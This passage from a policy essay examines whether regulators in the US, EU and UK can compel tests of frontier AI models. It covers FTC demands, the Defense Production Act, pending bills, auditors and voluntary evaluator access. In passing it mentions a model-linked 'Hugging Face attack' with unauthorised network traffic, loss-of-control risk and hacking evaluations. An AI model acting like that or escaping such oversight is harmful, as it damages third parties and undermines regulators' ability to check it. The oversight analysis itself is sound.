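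The narrower reading relies on the wording of the statute, which lets the FTC send a demand to someone it believes "may have any information" relevant to a violation. A developer doesn't have the result of a test that nobody has run. Section 6(b) may be the better basis for ordering a test, because it doesn't contain that phrase and lets the FTC require information about a company's business, conduct and practices. But an order to "answer specific questions" still sounds more like a questionnaire than a test.

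The FTC would have a reasonable chance in court of compelling a short, fixed test of a model already on sale, particularly if the test checked a claim the developer had made to customers. Its case would be much weaker for open-ended testing by its own officials, or for any test of an unreleased model. Consumers haven't bought an unreleased model, and the developer may have told them nothing about it.

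Since the 1970s the FTC has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If a developer advertises that its model can't help an attacker, the FTC can demand the tests behind the claim, and a developer with no tests may have broken the law for that reason alone. This encourages developers to test, but it could also encourage them to promise less.

A lawsuit would give the agency more access. Once it has sued, it can ask to test relevant evidence under the court rules, with a judge setting the terms. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers searched training data on machines that OpenAI had set up for them. The FTC can also write testing into a settlement. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement barred the chain from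 using the technology for security for five years and required it to test and monitor any similar system afterwards. Both routes require the FTC to build a case first, so neither would let it check a model before release.

### The Defense Production Act

The federal government has once legally required developers to report safety tests, through an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of *red-team* tests, in which people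 try to make a model do something harmful.

The reporting duty in Biden's order rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department had long used for compulsory surveys of industries that matter to defence. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring developers to report every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule or any court had decided whether the reporting duty was lawful.

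Critics plausibly objected that Congress meant section 705 to help the government learn what industry could produce for national defence, while Biden was using it to monitor the safety of commercial products. The government could answer that it can't judge how useful or dangerous AI is to the military without knowing what the models can do. This argument would be strongest for hacking and weapons and weakest for ordinary consumer harms.

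Biden's order covered only information, but section 705 also lets the president inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the act. A model is arguably property, so this is the closest existing American law comes to a power to examine one. The government would still have to show that "inspection" includes operating the model, and it would probably need a warrant if the developer refused. The act also requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand, and to make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. Someone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and the prison term might deter an executive even though the fine is trivial.

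Another part of the act lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the Defense Department threatened in February 2026 to use the act to make the company drop its restrictions on military uses of Claude. In theory, officials could instead place a priority order for testing access. The Commerce Department's rules let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, so a developer would have trouble refusing ordinary API access but could try to refuse to provide a version without safeguards.

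A president could therefore revive the reporting duty fairly quickly, and might be able to add inspections. But the next president could revoke the order as easily as Trump did, and most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

### Testing by agreement

Federal testing of frontier models currently depends on developers' consent. CAISI, the testing body in the Commerce Department, gets deeper access through its agreements than the FTC could confidently compel, and the early review set up by the June 2026 executive order is also voluntary. Neither arrangement gives officials a remedy if a developer withdraws.

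The FTC has long treated a company's broken promises to its customers, especially about privacy, as deception under consumer law. A developer that advertised government testing of its models and then withheld them from CAISI could face the same charge. The FTC could punish the false statement but probably couldn't make the developer hand over the model. It also couldn't act against a developer that had promised nothing.

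It would be a mistake for the FTC to ask CAISI for what developers have shown it, though doing so could save the FTC trouble. Developers who expected their test results to reach an enforcement agency would have good reason to give CAISI less, and CAISI couldn't make them give more. Commissioner Giancarlo gave much the same reason in the fight over trading code.

The White House's approach has begun to sound less voluntary. In October, according to Curi, the president's Super Intelligence Force, co-chaired by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. It isn't clear which statute, if any, supports the mandate. A task force can't create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one, so a developer that ignored the mandate might face political pressure but no fine.

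### What the bills would add

Members of Congress have proposed two solutions. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the government do the testing. In July 2026 the Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would leave most of that work to private firms. The bill had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

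| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | The Energy Department | Auditors and licensed verifiers that the developer hires |
| To what | Code, training data, weights and details of training, on request | Records, staff, systems and other information that the work reasonably requires |
| Which developers | Any that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Audits: those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and had revenue above $50 million. Verifiers: at least $10 billion and above $5 billion. Both count the past three years |
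| Penalty for refusing | At least $1 million a day, and a ban on release | Up to $1 million a day for each violation |
| Can officials stop a dangerous model? | Only if the developer isn't taking part | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the government the highest level of access. The Energy Department could ask for a model's weights and run classified tests, using attackers as skilled as real ones. Such an explicit duty would remove most of the doubt about whether Congress had authorised testing. The duties begin when a developer takes steps towards a training run, so officials wouldn't have to wait for a release.

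The bill contains no rules on how the department should protect the weights or when it should return them, and it gives developers no procedure for contesting a request. It bars a developer from releasing a model only if the developer refuses to take part. A developer could still sell a model that did alarmingly well on a weapons test, because the bill sends the results to the developer and uses them to advise Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

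The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license "independent verification organizations". Each of the largest developers would hire one to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report to the government at least every six months. The verifier could examine staff and systems, and would have to describe any significant limit the developer placed on its access. The under secretary could order an extra assessment after a serious incident or to check an earlier finding. Officials could see the unredacted report and its supporting materials.

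Verifiers have a broad right of access, but only for reviewing a developer's safety framework and risk controls. Access to "systems" probably includes running the model where the review requires it, although the bill doesn't say so. As with Britain's skilled person reviews, the developer pays and generally chooses the reviewer. The bill tries to counter this conflict of interest by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry, and by revoking the licence of any verifier that passes unsafe models. It also protects verifiers from most lawsuits, which removes one reason for them to be careful.

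The bill doesn't give the government the power to test a model itself, which matters most in an emergency. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary view that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A longer order would need a written finding and, if the secretary had published relevant methods, a technical assessment that applied them. Because the bill doesn't provide the access needed for that assessment, the secretary would have to rely on verifiers' papers or the developer's cooperation. The penalties for defying an order are up to $10 million a day for each violation and up to ten years in prison for wilful breaches.

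The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers over audits of catastrophic risk, expressly including requirements to provide access to a model, its weights or its source code. The sponsors had laws in California, New York and Illinois in mind, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill would not create a federal testing power to replace the state access rules it blocks.

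On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act first and leave the developer to challenge the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's version, officials would have to gather enough evidence to persuade a judge while the model stayed in use, so they would need good access to it even more. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

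### Prospects after the elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill and told Senate leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". But the House speaker signalled that the House wouldn't act before its recess, which lasted until after the elections (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

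The Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. All unfinished bills lapse then, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The change in control gives some advantage to government testing. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that includes a testing role for the federal government (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). She is in line to lead the committee, which received the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and did not bring it to a vote. Senate negotiators had separately been working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

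Strong AI legislation has become much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), but it would still need 60 Senate votes and President Trump's signature. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026) reports that Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He may be more willing to sign a bill that relies on private verifiers than one that sends model weights to the Energy Department.

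## Do the precedents support regulator-run evaluations?

Suppose an American developer with offices in London and Dublin plans to release a new model in four weeks. An agency hears that the model is unusually good at hacking and wants to measure that ability before the release. It plans to copy the UK AI Security Institute's network exercise and give the model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. That is at most a billion tokens, which a leading developer could easily spare. The agency also needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

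The EU's code of practice gives outside evaluators at least 20 working days, which would take up the agency's entire four weeks, so every day the agency spends on legal steps shortens the test.

### Five routes to the same test

The European Commission couldn't use a competition request, because skill at hacking has nothing to do with cartels or market power. If officials cited a competition concern as a pretext, such as a suspicion that the developer is withholding the model from rival security firms, the request could be annulled. The Court of Justice annulled the *Deutsche Bahn* inspections over a similar mismatch between stated and real purposes. Regulation 1/2003 would also stop officials from using the answers to judge how dangerous the model is. Even a genuine request could take too long, since Qualcomm got 10 to 12 weeks to supply its price and cost data.

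The FTC would need a link to an unfair or deceptive practice, which is hard to find when nobody has bought the model. A general promise to customers, such as a claim that the developer checks every model for dangerous abilities before release, might justify a demand for its existing test reports. These could be valuable, because a frontier developer has probably run its own hacking tests by this stage. Even if the FTC sent the demand on the first day, the developer would normally have 20 days to petition against it, leaving only eight. If the developer refused to comply, the FTC would still have to go to court.

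The CMA's power under section 69 has the most suitable wording. A notice could set the exercise, the number of attempts and the token budget, and the developer would have to run the test. But the results must be relevant to the CMA's work on digital markets, and Ofcom's similar power exists to enforce safety duties on online services. If Parliament had given a national security agency the same power, the agency could plausibly have a score within four weeks, though the developer's own staff would have produced it.

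Under bank-style supervision, examiners working full time at the developer would have known about the model during training and could have read the first hacking results as they came in. Running a new test would be harder. The nearest equivalent in finance is the attack testing that DORA requires, which takes at least 12 weeks and uses testers hired by the bank.

Article 92 of the AI Act is the only one of these powers that clearly lets officials run the test themselves. But the act covers companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models" in the EU, as quoted by Osborne Clarke, so the Commission would probably have to wait until a model's release to test it. It could use the four weeks to consult the AI Board, draft its access decision and test the developer's previous model, which would at least give it a baseline score.

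| Route | Trigger | What officials can reach | Who runs the test | Court check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition request | Suspected breach of competition law, or signs that a market isn't working | Answers, documents and data; perhaps a short, fixed test | The firm, if anyone | EU courts, if the firm sues | Up to 1% of yearly turnover, plus up to 5% of daily turnover for each day of delay |
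| FTC demand | Reason to believe that the firm has information about an unfair or deceptive practice | Documents, things and testimony; perhaps a report on a short test | The firm, if anyone | A federal judge, before any penalty | Contempt of court |
| UK test notice (section 69) | Relevance to the CMA's digital markets work | New test results | The firm; officials may watch if it has disobeyed a notice | A tribunal, if the firm challenges the notice | Fines on the EU's scale |
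| Bank-style supervision | A licence; no suspicion needed | All the firm's affairs, including its staff | The firm, or testers it hires, within limits the supervisor approves | Very little beforehand | Limits on a model's use; in the end, loss of the licence |
| Article 92 of the AI Act | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate, for a model on the EU market | The model, including its internals | The Commission or its experts | EU courts, if the firm sues | Up to 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million; limits on sale |

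None of these routes gives the agency its score before the release. The competition, consumer and UK powers have the wrong purpose, Article 92 starts too late, and no legislature has put AI developers under bank-style supervision. A court would probably never have to decide whether a power to collect evidence includes a power to experiment. The agency would do best to ask the developer for early access. In the US, the June 2026 executive order already provides for up to 30 days of it on a voluntary basis.

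The deadline and the unreleased model make this a hard case. If the model had gone on sale the day before, the Commission could demand the same access to it as the developer's own staff. The FTC could also argue for a short test of any claims the developer had made to customers about the model's hacking skills.

### Making do with existing powers

Few people argue outright that existing powers are broad enough for frontier models. The French and German competition authorities came close in 2019. They judged the usual tools adequate for the algorithms they had seen, and they counted running an algorithm on invented inputs as one of those tools.

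This view is stronger than the worked example suggests, because agencies have barely used the powers they have. The Commission has publicly demanded API access under the Digital Services Act only once, and there is no public sign that the CMA or Ofcom has ordered a test. Document powers can also obtain much of the important evidence, because frontier developers test their own models heavily. When a regulator formally demands the results, a misleading answer can be expensive, as it was for Facebook in the WhatsApp merger. A developer usually runs less risk when it chooses what to publish in a safety report.

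This works for a model already on sale and a question within the agency's remit, such as whether a chatbot steers shoppers towards its owner's products. It doesn't help with abilities the developer never looked for. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, meaning the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But even with plenty of records, the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack couldn't find out what the main model would have done in other circumstances.

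### A statute for experiments

How legislators have drafted laws is good evidence that a power to collect information doesn't include a power to run experiments. The British Parliament wrote an explicit power to order tests into two separate acts, and the EU did something similar in DORA and the AI Act. They would have had little reason to do so if an ordinary information request already covered testing, although legislatures do sometimes spell out what is already the law. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal want Congress to be equally explicit.

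*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches how such a law might expand. Developers would first tell the government about large training runs, their security and the results of their own safety tests. Later, public institutes would run the tests, with "structured access to the model, and perhaps the weights themselves", and regulators might decide whether to allow a release.

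Belfield would enforce this by making the supply of advanced AI chips depend on taking part. This is a clever way to deal with the biggest difference between banks and AI developers, which is that developers need no licence, because they do need chips that very few companies in the world can make. Belfield accepts that the scheme would make much less sense if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs.

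The main drawback of a statute is the time it takes. The AI Act became law in 2024, but the Commission couldn't use its testing powers until two years later. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts slow political institutions with AI models that could hardly program four years ago and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has commercial reasons to care about how Congress regulates AI, but legislation does move more slowly than the technology. Legislators also have to guess what evaluators will need. The AI Act, for example, doesn't expressly require developers to keep a model working until officials have tested it.

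### Supervisors and licensed auditors

Supervision would deal with the deadline in the worked example by starting long before it. Wills argues that supervision suits fields where companies know more than the government, and points to aviation, nuclear power and medicines. Supervisors would hear about a jump in ability while it was still known only inside the company. They could begin with informal advice and delay a release only if the advice didn't work. Companies that volunteered information could expect lighter treatment, a reason to be open that an investigator can't easily offer.

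A supervisor also wouldn't have to show that a model was on the market. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses, much as a bank's licence covers the whole bank and not each loan. If an AI law followed that pattern, an unreleased model would be part of the business that officials were entitled to examine.

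Brundage and colleagues would give much of the work to private auditors, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments' expertise. A separate body with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could take away their accreditation, as a public board does for the accountants who audit American listed companies. The proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance, depending on how much the auditors must rely on the developer's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the top level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Officials would face the same technical limits, but a developer that deceived them would risk a fine as well as a bad report.

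Auditors' independence is another problem. In November 2026 OpenAI engaged four outside groups to assess its models, including Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. That is to Goodfire's credit, but a licensing scheme can't count on every auditor refusing such an offer. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which would deal with job offers better than with takeovers.

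Supervision fits frontier AI better than investigation in most respects, but it is a larger political step. A legislature can add a testing power to an existing agency in a few clauses. To set up supervision, it would have to decide who needs permission to do what, and the supervisor would have to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they oversee.

### Agreements instead of orders

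The Trump administration prefers agreements with AI companies to regulation. When the White House announced its accord with the companies in September 2026, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

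Much of the evidence from banking and AI testing supports this preference. Hackers read the OCC's email for over a year, and the UK institute lost control of a hacking exercise although it has run such tests for longer than almost any other public body. A developer under an order also tends to provide only the minimum. One that has agreed to a test may volunteer things the testers didn't know to ask for, as OpenAI did when it let the Hugging Face investigators return.

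Developers have since agreed to much more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. It covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March, the same length of time that the agency has in the worked example. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November. It plans to let METR choose its own priorities and experiment on saved versions of a model from its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. No authority is known to have compelled access this deep.

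The evaluators' use of their findings is more restricted. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. At OpenAI, a team of six from Apollo Research will work for four months, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement because OpenAI agreed to it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September.

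Others doubt that voluntary oversight achieves much. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, object that outside evaluators can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything.

The best reply to the case for agreements is that a regulator could read the same evidence as METR in private and restrict the model without rivals learning anything. Redactions would therefore hurt a regulator less than they hurt METR, whose main power is to publish. A developer that can redact METR's evidence limits most of what METR can do.

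Agreements and legal powers can also support each other. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos with the EU less than two months before the Commission could have fined it for refusing. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks, and that statute made it binding only later. But today's agreements don't prove that developers would stay as open with a regulator that could ban their products, because the groups they have let in so far have no such power.

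### Past breaches and future risks

Competition authorities mostly investigate things that have already happened. They can search files for evidence of a cartel because somebody arranged it. A test of a model's hacking ability concerns attacks that may never take place, so a sceptic could fairly say that an agency running one has no breach to investigate and is therefore not conducting an investigation.

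In the Hugging Face attack, an investigator who needed evidence of wrongdoing before acting would have started after the damage was done. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, in the run-up to the attack, but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

Competition law has a forward-looking branch, merger control, in which American agencies normally get 30 days to review a proposed deal. Merger review is a better precedent for testing a frontier model than a cartel raid. A similar duty to notify and wait would give the agency in the worked example almost exactly the time it needs.

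The comparison is imperfect because most companies merge only occasionally, whereas a frontier developer may release several models a year and would lose ground to foreign rivals during each wait. Officials also can't predict real attacks from test scores the way they predict prices from sales records. But they can learn something important without predicting attacks. If a model can take over a simulated company network without help, officials know that anyone who gets hold of it may be able to do the same.

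### Records and behaviour

Unlike the contents of an email, a model's score depends on who collects it, so two honest evaluators can disagree about the same model. Deep access doesn't remove the problem. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence in the October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

Judges are used to weighing expert evidence about algorithms, as in the Trivago case. But with a model, the testing itself can become part of the dispute. A developer could claim that officials used an unrealistic test or gave the model hints.

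These objections matter much less when the model succeeds, because a success proves the model has the ability, whoever ran the test, while a failure proves little. Regulator-run tests therefore suit an authority that must prove a danger before it can act, as the Commission must before it can require measures against a systemic risk. They are much less suited to a regulator that must certify a model as safe, as under the release approvals Belfield describes. This is a reason to borrow from investigation, where the authority carries the burden of proof, even if supervision is the better precedent for almost everything else.

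### One case and many versions

EU competition investigations take five years on average, and a developer may replace its model several times in that period. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". Tests of a finished model also miss much of what happened during its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier.

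Investigators have some ways to deal with models that change after a case. The FTC can require later reports and tests, as it did in *Morton Salt* and in its settlement with Rite Aid. The European Commission's procedural rules for the AI Act let it reopen a closed case if the systemic risks from a model change significantly. But officials have to notice the change first, and a competition-style authority has nobody inside the company to report it.

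The analogy with competition law is weakest here, and the more promising proposals are all closer to supervision. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, at intervals, look again after each release or serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators stay inside developers continuously and report in detail at least every three months. This would take more work than testing before each release, and few regulators could staff it for every developer at once.

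An agency concerned only with dangerous abilities could test less often. Later versions of a model usually keep the skills of earlier ones, so a finding that a model can break into networks should stay useful for longer than a finding that it can't. Officials could test again when a developer reports a large improvement, and use document demands to check whether the developer has reported honestly.

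### Evidence that is dangerous to hold

A leaked cartel case file embarrasses companies and may help their rivals, whereas leaked weights or test prompts could help someone attack a hospital. The OCC breach suggests some agencies wouldn't notice an intruder for months.

The usual reply is that officials can work at the developer's site. GovAI researchers argue that this allows deeper access under stronger security controls, which can reduce the conflict between access and security. Bank examiners have worked in banks' offices for decades. Brundage and colleagues would let only some members of an auditing team see the most sensitive material, on site and under strict confidentiality terms, and would use AI to summarise what even those members shouldn't read directly. The AI summaries would need care, because the regulator would have to trust the model that wrote them.

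EU law already provides some safeguards. The AI Act requires authorities to ask only for data they strictly need, to protect it, and to delete it when they no longer need it. An outside expert who runs an evaluation for the European Commission must maintain security measures throughout the appointment, and the Commission's rules allow it to dismiss an expert who doesn't. Officials may still fail to meet these duties, but a court could take a poor security record into account when deciding whether a demand for model weights was proportionate.

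Confidentiality also makes a regulator harder to check. Anthropic says it uses outside evaluators partly because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A regulator would have the same reasons to keep its tests secret, so the public would have to trust the regulator instead of the developer. The OCC has had the same problem with its own secrecy rules. An AI regulator could publish whether it tested a model, how long it had and what it decided, but withhold the prompts and transcripts. Outsiders could then notice if it never tested anything or never found anything wrong, and attackers would get little help.
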